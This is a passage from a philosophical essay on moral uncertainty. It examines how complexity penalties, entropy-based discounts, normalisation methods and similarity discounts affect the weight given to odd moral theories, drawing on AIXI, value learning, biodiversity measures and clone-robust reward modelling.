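Measuring verdicts would treat the other theories more fairly, but a program that only returns verdicts leaves out how much is at stake, which MEC needs. A second program would have to supply the stakes, and its bits would count too. Whether we count the stakes affects the version of the exception theory that shrinks the ordinary theory's numbers in every other choice and moves the value to X. The shrinking adds no bits if we measure only verdicts, but it adds a few if we measure the numbers too, since the program then needs an instruction like "divide by 100".

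A bigger difficulty is that a pure single-act theory can be very short. Utilitarianism needs an account of welfare, and a program that could recognise welfare in a description of the physical world would be enormous. The theory that only funding X matters doesn't need an account of welfare. If utilitarianism takes 10,000 more bits to state, the penalty gives the single-act theory 2^10,000 times as much weight.

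Moral evidence can make up for some of this. The official's 20 test cases shifted the odds towards the ordinary theory by a factor of 127,000, or about 17 bits. At that rate she would need about 12,000 independent cases to overcome the 10,000 bits. People make a lot of moral judgements in a lifetime, but few of them are independent.

A better solution is conditional complexity. Rathmanner and Hutter suggest measuring each hypothesis's complexity relative to background knowledge, which the machine receives as an extra input. AIXI's case also shows the need for background knowledge. It starts with none, and *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) warns that nobody would want to ride in a car it drove, even though no other agent can do better in some environments without doing worse in others. If the machine already has people's shared concepts of welfare, harm and promising, utilitarianism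 becomes a short program. An exception theory uses the same concepts, so it still takes 40 bits more than the theory it copies.

The background should contain only general concepts. If it also contained the official's own files, today's grant would need no description. The exception would then take about 7 bits for X and perhaps 5 for the instruction. The exception theory would have 1/4,096 of the ordinary theory's weight, far more than it needs to win when A's lead is 0.00001. The penalty works on exception theories only if the person applying it describes the present case as one among a great many.

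### Probabilities over value functions

Work on AI has produced formal models in which an agent is uncertain about its own values. Dewey (2011), in *Learning what to value*, made an early proposal of this kind. According to LessWrong's article on *value learning*, he argued against training an agent simply to maximise rewards, since the rewards can come apart from what people actually value. Instead of one utility function, he would give the agent a pool of possible utility functions and a probability for each, which depends on the agent's history of interaction with the world. If *h* is a history and *U* is now a utility function, its expected value is

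$$V(h) = \sum_U P(U \mid h)\, U(h)$$

This has the same form as MEC, with utility functions in place of theories and probabilities in place of credences. The designers have to supply the probabilities, and one way to do so is to assign lower probabilities to more complex utility functions.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, develop the other half of the model. They replace AIXI's rewards with a utility function that assigns a number to an entire history. Their complexity penalty applies to environments, as in the original AIXI, and the utility function is fixed. So the agent is uncertain about the world but not about what is valuable. Combining this with Dewey's idea, and giving each utility function a weight according to its own complexity, would yield

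$$V(a) = \sum_U 2^{-K(U)} \sum_\nu 2^{-K(\nu)}\, E_\nu[U \mid a]$$

where *ν* (the Greek letter nu) is an environment and the last term is the normalised value that *U* assigns, on average, to what would follow from act *a* in that environment. One penalty applies to odd beliefs about the world and the other to odd values. This combined formula is an illustration and doesn't appear in either paper.

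Wyeth and Hutter also show that some value functions can't guide action. They describe an agent that is rewarded only the first time it takes a certain action, and taking it at step *t* earns 1 − 1/*t*. Waiting one more step is always better, but waiting forever earns nothing, so there is no best plan. To prevent this, they require utility functions to be continuous, which roughly means that events far enough in the future make arbitrarily little difference to the total.

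Requiring continuity is a poor way to exclude single-act moral theories. The theory about the soup at 8:15 satisfies the requirement, because nothing after 8:15 affects the value it assigns. The requirement could instead exclude a utilitarianism that counts all future generations, unless that theory discounts the future or the total is limited in some other way.

Some programs that are meant to predict an environment stop making predictions partway through, and no algorithm can identify these programs in advance. The probabilities then add up to less than 1. Researchers have often interpreted the missing probability as the agent's chance of dying. Wyeth and Hutter propose treating it as ignorance instead, and examine a rule that evaluates each plan by the worst case compatible with what the program does predict. A prior on values would have a similar problem, because a program for a moral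 theory could run forever on some outcomes without returning a number. The designers would have to choose how to count the missing number, since counting it as zero would give different expected values from counting it as the worst possible value.

### Stand-ins for a quantity nobody can compute

No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. To show that a 280-bit program is the shortest that prints a million 9s, we would have to rule out every shorter program. Some of those never stop running, and no general method can tell us which. We can keep finding shorter programs but may never know that we have found the shortest. AIXI inherits this problem, and Hutter, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, calls it the model's major drawback.

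Rathmanner and Hutter reply that an ideal can be useful even if nobody can reach it. Perfect chess would require searching every possible continuation to the end of the game, which is infeasible, but programs that search only a small fraction of them beat world champions. There are several such approximations for complexity.

The best known is the minimum description length principle, which favours the hypothesis that allows the shortest description of the data. The closely related minimum message length approach adds the length of the hypothesis to the length of the data once the hypothesis is known. The following invented example applies this to 1,000 moral judgements that people have reached on reflection. A theory that gets some of them wrong needs a list of its mistakes, and the figures give the approximate length of that list in bits.

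| Theory | Extra bits to state it | Judgements it gets wrong | Bits to list the mistakes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain theory | 0 | 10 | 78 | 78 |
| Plain theory with a clause on promises | 50 | 2 | 19 | 69 |
| Plain theory with an exception for X | 40 | 10 | 78 | 118 |

The clause on promises is longer than the exception for X, but the theory with the clause has a lower total than the plain theory because the clause corrects eight mistakes. If credences are proportional to 2 to the power of minus the total, the theory with the clause is about 500 times as credible as the plain one. The exception corrects no mistakes, so its 40 bits only make the theory less credible. This answers the worry that a complexity penalty would always favour crude theories over subtle ones. A complicated theory can make up for the penalty by fitting people's judgements better, which an exception theory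 can't do.

The result depends on how people encode the theories, and they could easily disagree about how to encode real ones. One way to reduce this disagreement is to fix a family of theories in advance. Suppose every theory in the family consists of ten duties with an 8-bit weight for each. The weights then take 80 bits in every theory, and any override for a particular case adds to that. Computer scientists have done something similar with environments. The algorithm MC-AIXI-CTW considers only environments in the form of a certain kind of tree, whose complexity is easy to calculate. Hutter reports that it learnt noughts and crosses, a simple form of poker and Pac-Man without being told the rules. But restricting the family brings back the problem of theories that start with no credence.

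Leonid Levin's version of complexity avoids the problem of programs that never stop by adding the logarithm of the running time to the length of the program. A program that runs forever then has infinite complexity, so the search can end. Under this measure, if forecasting all the consequences of an act takes a million times as long as checking whether it breaks a promise, utilitarianism would be about 20 bits more complex for that reason alone, and its weight would fall by a factor of a million. Slow computation is a good reason to use a simpler rule in practice, but it is hard to see why it should make a moral theory less likely to be true.

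## The view that theories with concentrated values should get less weight

A complexity penalty doesn't restrain some single-act theories because they are too short. Millidge suggests measuring entropy, which depends only on how evenly a theory spreads its value over the options. A single-act theory therefore scores badly regardless of its length.

### Turning a theory's values into a distribution

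Claude Shannon introduced this kind of entropy in 1948 to study communication. For shares *s₁*, *s₂* and so on that add up to 1, it is

$$H = -(s_1 \log_2 s_1 + s_2 \log_2 s_2 + \dots + s_n \log_2 s_n)$$

A share of zero adds nothing to the entropy. The shares are usually probabilities, but the formula works for anything that divides a whole into parts, including a theory's total value. Each option's share is its score divided by the sum of the theory's scores for all the options. If a theory scores three options at 6, 3 and 3, the shares are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Their base-2 logarithms are −1, −2 and −2, so the entropy is 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/2 = 1.5 bits. Shares can't be negative, so if a theory has negative scores, we first have to lower its zero point.

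Entropy is easier to interpret as 2^*H*, because a theory with entropy *H* is as spread out as one that divides its value equally among 2^*H* options. For the theory with three options, 2^*H* is about 2.8.

Here is what the formula gives for a choice among 100 acts:

- A single-act theory gives one act a share of 1. The logarithm of 1 is 0, so the entropy is 0 bits.
- A theory that approves half the acts equally gives each of 50 acts a share of 1/50. The entropy is log₂ 50, or 5.64 bits.
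- A theory that is indifferent between all the acts gives each a share of 1/100. The entropy is log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits, which is the maximum.

In the official's choice among 100 applicants, the ordinary theory falls less than a hundredth of a bit short of the maximum, because 98 of the applicants would save the same number of lives. Halving the number of approved acts takes away only one bit, so a theory would have to approve as few as 10 of the 100 acts to lose half the maximum.

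### Entropy across theories

Millidge also uses entropy for a separate purpose, which takes up much more of his essay. It concerns how a person's credence is spread across theories when new moral evidence comes in. He takes the method from the physicist Edwin Jaynes, who held that we should never assume more than we know. Among all the probability distributions that fit what we know, Jaynes's rule selects the one with the highest entropy. For someone who already has credences, the corresponding rule is to adopt the new credences that fit the evidence while departing least from the old ones. Relative entropy measures the departure:

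$$D = \sum_i \text{new}_i \,\log_2 \frac{\text{new}_i}{\text{old}_i}$$

Suppose someone has a credence of 0.5 in a theory that ignores animals, 0.3 in one that counts them fully and 0.2 in one that counts them at half weight. She then becomes convinced that the two theories that count animals deserve 0.6 between them. Credences of 0.4, 0.36 and 0.24 would fit this, as would 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1. The first set departs from her old credences by 0.03 bits and the second by 0.14, so the update selects the first. The odds between the two theories that count animals stay at 3 to 2, since she has learnt nothing that bears on them.

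This update doesn't stop single-act theories and may even help them, because someone who starts with even credences and keeps them as even as the evidence allows will still give strange theories a good deal of credence. The proposal to discount concentrated theories concerns how value is spread within each theory, and from here on "entropy" refers to that spread.

### How rescaling affects the danger

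How much we need to discount a theory with concentrated values depends on how we have already rescaled the theories. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord 2020) compares several ways of rescaling, including equal range, equal variance and equal sum. Equal sum sets each theory's worst option at 0 and makes every theory's scores add up to the same total. The economist Amartya Sen mentioned equal sum in 1970 when he argued that equal range had no special claim to fairness.

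Suppose a person has credence *p* in a single-act theory that values only act X, and the rest of her credence in a theory that approves 50 of the 100 acts equally. X is among the 50 acts it disapproves of. The case is invented, and the thresholds here and below are fresh calculations, not published results. After rescaling, let *g* be the single-act theory's gap between X and the other acts, and let *h* be the other theory's gap between approved and disapproved acts. X wins when *pg* is greater than (1 − *p*)*h*, which means when

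$$p > \frac{h}{g + h}$$

| What the rescaling equalises | Single-act theory's gap (*g*) | Other theory's gap (*h*) | Credence needed for capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 1 | 1 | above 50% |
| Variance | 10.05 | 2 | about 16.6% |
| Sum | 1 | 0.02 | about 2% |

The figures for range and sum follow from the definitions. For variance, suppose each theory starts with scores of 1 and 0. The single-act theory's average score is 0.01, and its variance is 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, about 0.0995, and dividing by it turns a gap of 1 into 10.05. The other theory has an average of 0.5, a variance of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so its gap becomes 2.

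The thresholds move further apart as the number of acts grows. With a million acts and the same two theories, the threshold is still 50% under equal range, but only about 0.2% under equal variance and about 0.0002% under equal sum.

Millidge assumes that each theory has a fixed total of value to spread over states of the world, which is a version of equal sum and makes his problem unusually severe. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord point out that, for a fixed number of options, equal sum is formally the same as equalising the distance from the average option to the worst. They reject this method because it gives too much influence to theories on which a few options stand far above the rest, of which a single-act theory is the extreme case.

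Equalising the range without considering entropy can also let an unlikely theory decide what to do, as MacAskill and colleagues illustrate with another case about Sophie. She has 99% credence in a utilitarianism whose scale runs from forcing 10 billion people to live in agony up to saving 10 billion lives. She gives the other 1% to an absolutist theory on which every act is either permissible or wrong, with little difference between wrongs. A murderer is at her door, and a lie would save her family. If both theories have the same range across all possible decisions, the lie is as bad on the absolutist theory as the 10 billion lives of agony are on the utilitarian one. So she mustn't lie, even if her credence in absolutism were only 0.000001%.

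Equal variance does better here because an absolutist theory, with nearly all its options at one end of the scale or the other, has a large variance for its range. MacAskill and colleagues also give two general arguments that equal variance is the right way to give theories equal influence. The first treats a theory as a point whose coordinates are its scores for the options. A theory that scores all options equally never affects a decision, so we can measure a theory's influence by its distance from the nearest such point, which is proportional to its standard deviation. The second argument is based on voting power. If we slightly increase our credence in a theory, our choice should improve by that theory's standards, and the expected improvement should be the same for every theory. They show that, on their definitions, only equal variance achieves this.

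MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord are more cautious. They find that other reasonable assumptions about equal influence lead to equal range or to one of two less familiar methods. The first equalises the average distance from the median option, and the second equalises the average difference between pairs of options. In the 100-act case, the capture threshold is about 2% under the first and 3.8% under the second. They still favour equal variance because it is the only method they can derive on both of their approaches. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a post by another researcher who worked with them on the problem, says that the search for a principled method failed "in a certain sense". Requiring equal influence therefore doesn't determine whether a single-act theory needs 50% credence or 2% to capture the decision.

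Even the 50% figure for equal range holds only if we rescale the theories separately for each decision. MacAskill and colleagues tentatively prefer this approach, because a person can estimate the range or variance of the options in front of her but not of every conceivable option. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord prefer to rescale across all the decisions a person might face, partly because rescaling separately can produce cycles, in which she should choose A over B, B over C, and C over A.

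Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely decisions with 100 acts each, and the single-act theory is indifferent in all but one. Its average range is a thousandth of what it was, so equalising the average range multiplies its gap in the remaining decision by 1,000. The threshold falls from 50% to about 0.1%, or from 16.6% to about 0.6% if average variance is equalised instead. If influence should be equal over a lifetime, a theory with no influence in 999 decisions gets a very large influence in the remaining one.

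Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, grants that normalisation avoids fanaticism but objects that it ignores real differences in stakes. He is right about high-stakes theories, which are the ones he discusses. But a single-act theory can still dominate after normalisation, and rescaling across a lifetime of decisions can increase its influence.

### A rule based on entropy

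Millidge doesn't say how low entropy should affect a theory's weight. The simplest rule would multiply each theory's credence by its entropy. A single-act theory has zero entropy, so it would get no weight, even from someone who was 99% sure of it.

A gentler rule starts with equal sums and multiplies each theory's values by 2 to the power of its entropy in bits. If a theory approves *k* acts equally and gives the others nothing, each approved act has a share of 1/*k*. The entropy is log₂ *k*, so the multiplier is *k*, and

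$$\frac{1}{k} \times 2^{\log_2 k} = 1$$

Every act a theory approves now scores 1, whether the theory approves only X or half of the 100 acts. X therefore wins only if its theory has more than 50% credence. For simple theories like these, the rule has the same effect as equalising the range within each decision.

It also stops the single-act theory from deciding the official's choice. Her ordinary theory has a multiplier of about 99.7, which raises applicant A's score from 0.015 to about 1.50 and X's from 0.005 to about 0.50. With 1% credence in the single-act theory, A's expected choiceworthiness is 1.48 and X's is 0.50. For X to win, she would need nearly 50% credence in that theory, when just under 1% was enough before.

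Giving the theories equal variance would have protected her even without a discount. Almost all the applicants are tied at 100 lives, so the variance of the ordinary theory is small. The difference between A and X is therefore about 14 standard deviations on that theory, while the difference between X and the rest is about 10 on the single-act theory. The single-act theory would capture her decision only if her credence in it were above about 58%. Her original problem therefore arose in large part from giving the theories equal sums.

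### Dependence on the zero point

Suppose we add 1 to every score in the single-act theory, so that X scores 2 and the other 99 acts score 1. The gaps between acts stay the same, but X's share of the total falls from 1 to 2/101, and the entropy rises from 0 to about 6.6 bits, almost the maximum. Unless the theory has a real zero, it is still the same theory, but it has gone from being as concentrated as possible to being one of the least concentrated.

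Moving the zero that far hardly changes the outcome under the rule, because X's lead has become a small part of the total. Capture now takes a credence of 50.3% instead of 50%. A smaller shift makes capture much easier. If we add 1/32 to every score, X has exactly a quarter of the total and the other 99 acts share the rest. The entropy is 5.78 bits, higher than that of the theory that approves half the acts. The multiplier is about 55, so X scores 13.8 and each of the others about 0.4. A credence of 7% is then enough for capture.

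Without any discount, this version of the theory would need 7.6%, so the penalty meant to restrain it has made capture slightly easier. Nearly all the entropy comes from the small shares on the other 99 acts, but the multiplier also applies to the large share on X.

One could require every theory's worst available option to score 0, which would remove the added 1/32 and bring the entropy back to zero. A theory indifferent between all options would need an exception, because it would have only zeros and so no shares to measure. The requirement also doesn't help with a theory whose values really are distributed in this way. Suppose X has a quarter of the value, 98 acts share three quarters equally, and the remaining act has none. The worst option already scores 0, but the entropy is 5.77 bits and a credence of about 7% is still enough for capture. Someone could easily hold such a theory, believing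 that one thing matters a great deal today and almost everything else matters a little.

Another possible repair is to replace Shannon's formula with min-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the largest share alone. If X has a quarter of the value, min-entropy is 2 bits and the multiplier is 4, so X scores 1. The same calculation gives every theory's best option a score of 1. If the worst option is fixed at 0, this is the same as equal range. Sophie then can't lie to the murderer if we apply equal range across all possible decisions.

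### Dependence on the list of options

Someone also has to decide what counts as a single option. Suppose the official can pay X's grant on any of ten days, and the theory in X's favour assigns the same value to each day. If we list these as ten options, each has a tenth of the theory's value, and the theory's entropy rises from 0 to log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. A rule that excludes theories below 3 bits would exclude this one before the split but not after. The split makes no difference under the multiplication rule in this case, because each date has a share of 0.1 and a multiplier of 10.

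The scaling that gives theories equal variance also depends on the list of options. MacAskill and colleagues consider four options that score 18, 16, 6 and 0 on one theory and 10, 4, 4 and 22 on another. Both theories have a variance of 54. If the fourth option turns out to be two options with no morally relevant difference, the variances become 59.2 and 66.2, so we would have to rescale both theories again.

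Their solution is to give each option a size, with the sizes adding up to 1. If the fourth option had a size of 1/4, its two variants might have 1/8 each, and both variances would stay at 54. The same idea works for entropy if we compare each share of value with the size of the option it belongs to:

$$D = \sum_i s_i \log_2 \frac{s_i}{m_i}$$

Here *mᵢ* is the size of option *i*. This is relative entropy again, but it compares shares of value with sizes of options, whereas the update compared new credences with old ones. A higher score means a more concentrated theory. If all 100 applicants have a size of 1/100, the single-act theory scores log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits. After the split, each payment date has a tenth of the value and a size of 1/1,000, so the ratio of value to size is still 100 and the score is still 6.64 bits. The theory that approves half the acts scores 1 bit, and complete indifference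 scores 0.

This deals with splitting once the sizes are settled, but people can disagree about the sizes. The official could instead divide her options into "fund X" and "fund someone else", each with a size of 1/2. On that measure the single-act theory scores only 1 bit, the same as a theory that approves half of 100 equally sized acts. Giving the applicants equal sizes seems more natural here, but many choices have no such obvious units, and someone who wants X to win has a reason to argue for the two-option measure.

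Removing an option can also change the result. In another case from MacAskill and colleagues, a manager is choosing between applicants A, B and C. He has 30% credence in a theory that ranks them in that order, 30% in one that ranks them B, C, A, and 40% in one that ranks them C, A, B. If each theory gives its top applicant 2, the second 1 and the last 0, C wins with an expected score of 1.1, ahead of A on 1.0 and B on 0.9. If A withdraws and we rescale the theories to the smaller choice, B wins, because theories with 60% of the credence rank B above C. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* points out that no method that rescales theories and adds up the results can be independent of irrelevant alternatives, unless one theory dictates the outcome.

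### Theories that entropy misjudges

Suppose a lifeguard sees one person drowning. She has 100 options, and only one of them is a rescue. A theory on which only her duty to perform the rescue matters has an entropy of 0 bits, like the theory that only funding X matters. The theory may be general, and its value is concentrated here only because there is one way to save the swimmer. A rule that multiplied credence by entropy would give the duty no weight when it applied. The gentler rule would still let the duty prevail over a theory that approved 50 ways of staying on the beach, provided the lifeguard had more than 50% credence in the duty.

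Measuring entropy over many decisions can separate these two theories. If 1,000 occasions each offer one possible rescue, the rescue theory spreads its value over 1,000 acts and scores almost 10 bits, while the theory about X still scores 0.

But measuring concentration over many decisions makes an exception theory harder to detect. Suppose there are 1,000 decisions with 100 acts each, and an ordinary theory approves half the acts in every decision, but not X, which is one of today's options. It approves 50,000 acts in total and has an entropy of 15.610 bits. An exception theory that agrees with it in the other 999 decisions but approves only X today has an entropy of 15.608 bits. Under the multiplication rule, this exception theory isn't very dangerous. It gives X no more value than any other act it approves, so it needs about 50% credence to make X win.

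The version that moves 99% of its value to X has an entropy of only about 0.24 bits, and capture under the multiplication rule requires a credence of about 46%, so the discount works in this case. But if the theory puts only 10% of its value on X and spreads the other 90% over the acts that the ordinary theory approves in the remaining decisions, its entropy is 14.5 bits, only slightly below the ordinary theory's. The multiplier is about 23,400, so X scores about 2,340, compared with 1 for each act that the ordinary theory approves. A credence of about one in 2,300 is enough for capture.

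Without the discount, that theory would have needed a credence of about one in 5,000. With the discount, an applicant who invented a theory to favour himself would do better if it assigned nine tenths of the value elsewhere.

Absolute prohibitions can also escape the reduction in weight. If a theory forbids one of 100 acts and permits the others equally, it spreads its value over 99 acts and scores log₂ 99, or 6.63 bits, just short of the maximum. The theory that all that matters is that A doesn't get today's grant has the same score, though it is as peculiar as the one about X. With equal variance, its gap between A and everyone else is 10.05, the same size as the single-act theory's gap in favour of X. The two theories can therefore influence a decision equally, even though their entropies are at opposite ends of the scale.

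One could catch theories like this by also measuring how concentrated a theory's disvalue is. But then a ban on murder would count as concentrated whenever exactly one of the available acts was a murder.

Entropy also doesn't identify high-stakes theories. Multiplying all of a theory's scores by a million leaves every share, and so the entropy, unchanged. And if a lie is infinitely wrong, as on the reading of absolutism that leads Doug to let ten people die, no finite shift of the zero point can make all the scores non-negative, so the theory's entropy is undefined.

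## The view that similar theories should share their weight

Even a moral theory that is short and spreads its value evenly over the options can gain too much influence through prior hacking. If a person gives equal credence to every theory on her list and replaces one of two rivals with nine near-copies of it, her total credence in that view rises from 1/2 to 9/10. An adversary can do this on purpose, but it can also happen by accident, because philosophers write up more versions of some theories than of others.

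A similarity discount makes the copies share. Let *Zᵢⱼ* be the similarity of theories *i* and *j*, from 0 for theories with nothing in common to 1 for identical ones. Each theory's weight is then

$$w_i = \frac{1}{Z_{i1} + Z_{i2} + \dots + Z_{in}}$$

The sum includes the theory's similarity to itself, which is 1, so a theory unlike any other keeps a weight of 1. If three copies have a mutual similarity of 0.9, the sum for each is 1 + 0.9 + 0.9 = 2.8, and each has a weight of 1/2.8, or about 0.36. Together they count as 3/2.8, or about 1.07 theories, instead of 3. The table compares groups of different sizes with a single unrelated rival.

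| Copies | Theories they count as | Their share with the discount | Their share without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 1.07 | 51.7% | 75% |
| 9 | 1.10 | 52.3% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 1.11 | 52.6% | 99.9% |

If versions of a theory have a mutual similarity of 0.9, together they never count as more than 1/0.9 (about 1.11) theories, however many there are. The limit would be two theories if the similarity were 0.5. Earlier, adding eighteen variants of the theory that ignores animals moved the diner's score for eating meat from −40 to 5. If all nineteen versions have a mutual similarity of 0.9, the discount brings the score back to −37.5.

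### Counting species

Ecologists have had much the same problem with counting species. Leinster and Meckes (2015), in *Maximizing diversity in biology and beyond*, point out that a meadow with ten dramatically different plants seems more diverse than one with ten kinds of grass, though both have ten species. They use a family of measures that Leinster and Christina Cobbold introduced in 2012. If *pⱼ* is the proportion of the community that belongs to species *j*, the "ordinariness" of species *i* is

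$$(Zp)_i = Z_{i1}p_1 + Z_{i2}p_2 + \dots + Z_{in}p_n$$

which is how similar an individual picked at random will be, on average, to species *i*. Diversity is 1 divided by the average ordinariness. The result is an effective number of species, so a score of 32.8 means that the community is nearly as diverse as 33 completely dissimilar species in equal proportions.

For three equally common species with a mutual similarity of 0.9, the ordinariness of each is 2.8/3, and the diversity is 3/2.8, or 1.07 again. Ecologists disagree about how much rare species should matter, so there is a family of diversity measures, with a different kind of average for each setting. When every species is equally ordinary, as here, every setting gives the same diversity. The discount's total for a list of theories always equals the diversity of an equal mixture of those theories, measured at the setting where rare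 species matter as much as common ones.

Leinster and Meckes also ask which proportions would make a community as diverse as possible. In a pond with two very similar species of frog and one of newt, equal shares would make two-thirds of the animals frogs, so they expect the answer to be closer to a quarter for each frog species and a half for the newt. If the two frog species have a similarity of 0.9 to each other and 0 to the newt, the exact figures are 25.6%, 25.6% and 48.7%, the same shares that the discount gives. Their main theorem is that some set of proportions maximises diversity on every setting at once.

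Adopting those proportions as credences would be a mistake, because they can leave a theory out altogether. Suppose a compromise theory has a similarity of 0.7 to each of two opposed theories, which have nothing in common. Diversity is greatest when the opposed theories get half the weight each and the compromise gets none. No later argument could then raise the compromise's credence above zero. The simple discount is much more sensible, giving the compromise 26% and the others 37% each.

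### Clones in elections and in AI training

In voting theory, a clone is a candidate that voters regard as equivalent to another one. In 1987, Nicolaus Tideman introduced independence of clones, the requirement that adding such candidates not change who wins. Several well-known voting rules fail it, including the Borda count, in which each voter gives a candidate one point for every candidate ranked below it. If three voters prefer A to B and two prefer B to A, A wins by 3 points to 2. If we add B′, which every voter ranks just below B, A gets 6 points, B gets 7 and B′ gets 2. B now wins, though no voter has changed their mind about A and B.

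Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, found the same fault in a standard way of training language models. Developers show people pairs of answers, ask which they prefer, and use the choices to fit a reward function, which gives each answer a number. The usual model of the choices is

$$P(x \text{ beats } y) = \frac{e^{r(x)}}{e^{r(x)} + e^{r(y)}}$$

where *r* is the reward. A lead of 1 means that people choose the better answer about 73% of the time. When people have different tastes, a single set of rewards usually can't fit all their choices, and the compromise depends on which answers happen to be in the data. The standard method ranks answers by how often they win on average against all the others, which is close to the Borda count.

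Procaccia and colleagues work with approximate clones, which are answers so alike that everyone values them almost equally, such as two texts that differ by one synonym. They call a method robust if adding an answer close enough to an existing one hardly changes the existing answers' rewards, and the two similar answers get nearly the same reward. They require this only when the data match the population's real preferences, and they prove that the standard method isn't robust even then.

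Procaccia and colleagues propose weighting each answer by how much of the space of possible answers lies closer to it than to any other answer in the data, then multiplying each comparison by the weights of both its answers. They prove that this version is robust. They also tested both methods on descriptions of Paris, using a language model to write the descriptions and to play three types of reader, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. When they added near-copies to the data, the topic that the standard method rewarded most changed from romance to art, while the weighted method's rewards stayed roughly the same. The test used only one prompt and simulated readers, and they say it doesn't show how common near-copies are in practice.

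The parallel with moral uncertainty is inexact because the clones in an election are options, while moral theories are more like voters, whom elections normally count equally. *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (Berriaud and Wattenhofer, 2025) covers a closer case. Benchmarks for AI models combine scores on many tasks, so each task is like a voter, and near-duplicate tasks give some abilities too much influence. Nobody thinks tasks have a right to equal votes, and the same is surely true of moral theories.

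Berriaud and Wattenhofer object to how the weights used by Procaccia and colleagues divide a group's total among its members. In an example from Procaccia and colleagues, three answers are at corners of a square, and one of them has a weight of 0.375. When they add a near-copy of that answer a tenth of a side away, the original's weight falls to 0.025 and the copy gets 0.395. The pair's total is close to the original's earlier weight, but the copy has 94% of it. An exact copy would split the weight evenly with the original, so a small difference in position makes a large difference in weight. Someone who could choose where to put a near-copy of a moral theory could use this to displace the original.

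### Rules for sharing

Berriaud and Wattenhofer start from conditions that any system of weights should meet. Every item should have some weight, near-copies should have nearly equal weights, and moving an item slightly should change the weights only slightly. They show that equal treatment of near-copies conflicts with requiring a cluster of near-copies to have the same total weight as the single item they copy, although this requirement also seems natural.

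Suppose one theory stands alone and three others form a tight cluster far away. By symmetry, the lone theory should get 1/2 of the weight and the cluster 1/2. If two theories in the cluster are much closer to each other than to the third, they count as one theory within the cluster, so the third gets 1/4 and they get 1/8 each. If the whole cluster then shrinks but keeps its shape, its three theories become practically identical, yet one still has twice the weight of each of the others.

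Berriaud and Wattenhofer give up the condition about totals and require only that adding a near-copy leaves the weights of distant items almost unchanged. They construct weights that satisfy this by giving each point in the space one vote, split equally among all the items within a fixed distance of it. For example, suppose two theories are at 0 and 10 on a line and the distance is 1. Each gets the votes from a stretch of length 2, so each has 50% of the weight. If we add a near-copy at 10.1, it shares most of its votes with the theory at 10. The theory at 0 ends up with 48.8% and the other two with 25.6% each.

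Exact weights of this kind are hard to compute for large sets, but random sampling gives good approximations. The method requires that the items have positions in ordinary Euclidean space and that someone supply a measure of the distance between them. Such a measure is much harder to supply for moral theories than for the text of two answers.

### When a discount penalises twice

A discount for similar theories corrects for giving equal credence to each theory on a list, but coherent credences don't need this correction. When versions of a theory divide a fixed credence, as Sophie's two versions of utilitarianism did, the division already reduces each version's weight, and a discount would reduce it again.

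The error can be large. In the original meat case, the diner's 0.2 credence in the theory that counts animals is enough to make her abstain. Suppose people who care about animals work out nine versions of their theory, with a mutual similarity of 0.9, and she divides her 0.2 among them. The discount divides each version's credence by 8.2, so their total falls from 0.2 to about 0.024, or 3% of the weight after rescaling. Working out the theory in more detail has therefore changed the recommendation from abstaining to eating, which now scores about +7.

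It doesn't help to weight the similarities by credence, as ecologists weight species by how common they are. A theory unlike any other would then have its credence divided by itself, so two theories with nothing in common would get equal weight even if the person were 99% sure of one of them.

A discount can also help single-act theories. Suppose the official awarding the grant lists 99 versions of her ordinary theory, with a mutual similarity of 0.9, and one theory on which only funding X matters. If she gives all 100 equal credence, the single-act theory gets 1%. The discount reduces the 99 versions to the equivalent of 1.11 theories, while the single-act theory, which resembles none of them, still counts as 1, so its share rises to 47%. The list has only one theory of that kind because hardly anyone finds such theories plausible, so its lack of similar theories is not the merit it would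 be if the list were a fair sample of reasonable views.

So a discount is useful only when the number of listed versions has affected the credences. A person can prevent that effect by first giving credence to broad families of theories and then dividing each family's credence among its members, though she then has to decide what the families are.

### What a complexity penalty already does

A complexity penalty based on Solomonoff's prior leaves little for a similarity discount to do. Suppose the program for a core theory is ℓ bits long, and each variant consists of that program followed by an addition *d* of |*d*| bits. If the additions form a prefix-free code, Kraft's inequality applies to them, and the total weight of all the variants is

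$$\sum_d 2^{-(\ell + |d|)} = 2^{-\ell}\sum_d 2^{-|d|} \le 2^{-\ell}$$

This total is no more than the weight of one theory of ℓ bits. Nine variants could each add 4 bits, for a total of 9/16 of that weight. A million variants would each need to add about 20 bits, for a total of about 95% of it. When there are more variants, a typical one has to be longer and so gets less weight, which offsets the increase in number.

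The plain theory needs a share of this weight too. If one extra bit indicates whether an addition follows, the plain theory gets half of 2^−ℓ and all the variants together get the other half. Someone who had listed only the plain theory could therefore at most double the total weight on its side by adding variants. Against a rival that started with equal weight, that side's share could rise from 50% to at most two-thirds. Even that gain disappears if the prior covers every theory from the start, because there are then no variants left to add.

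The shortest program for a variant may not consist of a core plus an addition. The bound then holds only up to a constant factor, provided a short program can recover the core from the variant. The factor depends on the programming language and the length of that recovery program. It could be large, but it does not grow with the number of variants. Adding a similarity discount would penalise the variants a second time.

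### When a favourite theory has several versions

My Favourite Theory, which the philosopher Edward Gracely proposed in 1996 and Lockhart named, has the opposite fault. As in Sophie's case, if a person divides a view with 60% credence into, say, three versions at 20% each, it loses to a rival with 40%. Anyone who uses the rule therefore needs to know when two theories count as one.

Gustafsson and Olle Torpman offered an answer in 2014, which MacAskill and colleagues quote. They count two theories as versions of the same theory if and only if the person is certain that she will never face a situation in which the theories prescribe different things. The three versions would then count as one theory with 60% if they disagreed only about, for example, the duties of immortal beings. This makes the rule less arbitrary, because it no longer depends on how finely a philosopher draws distinctions.

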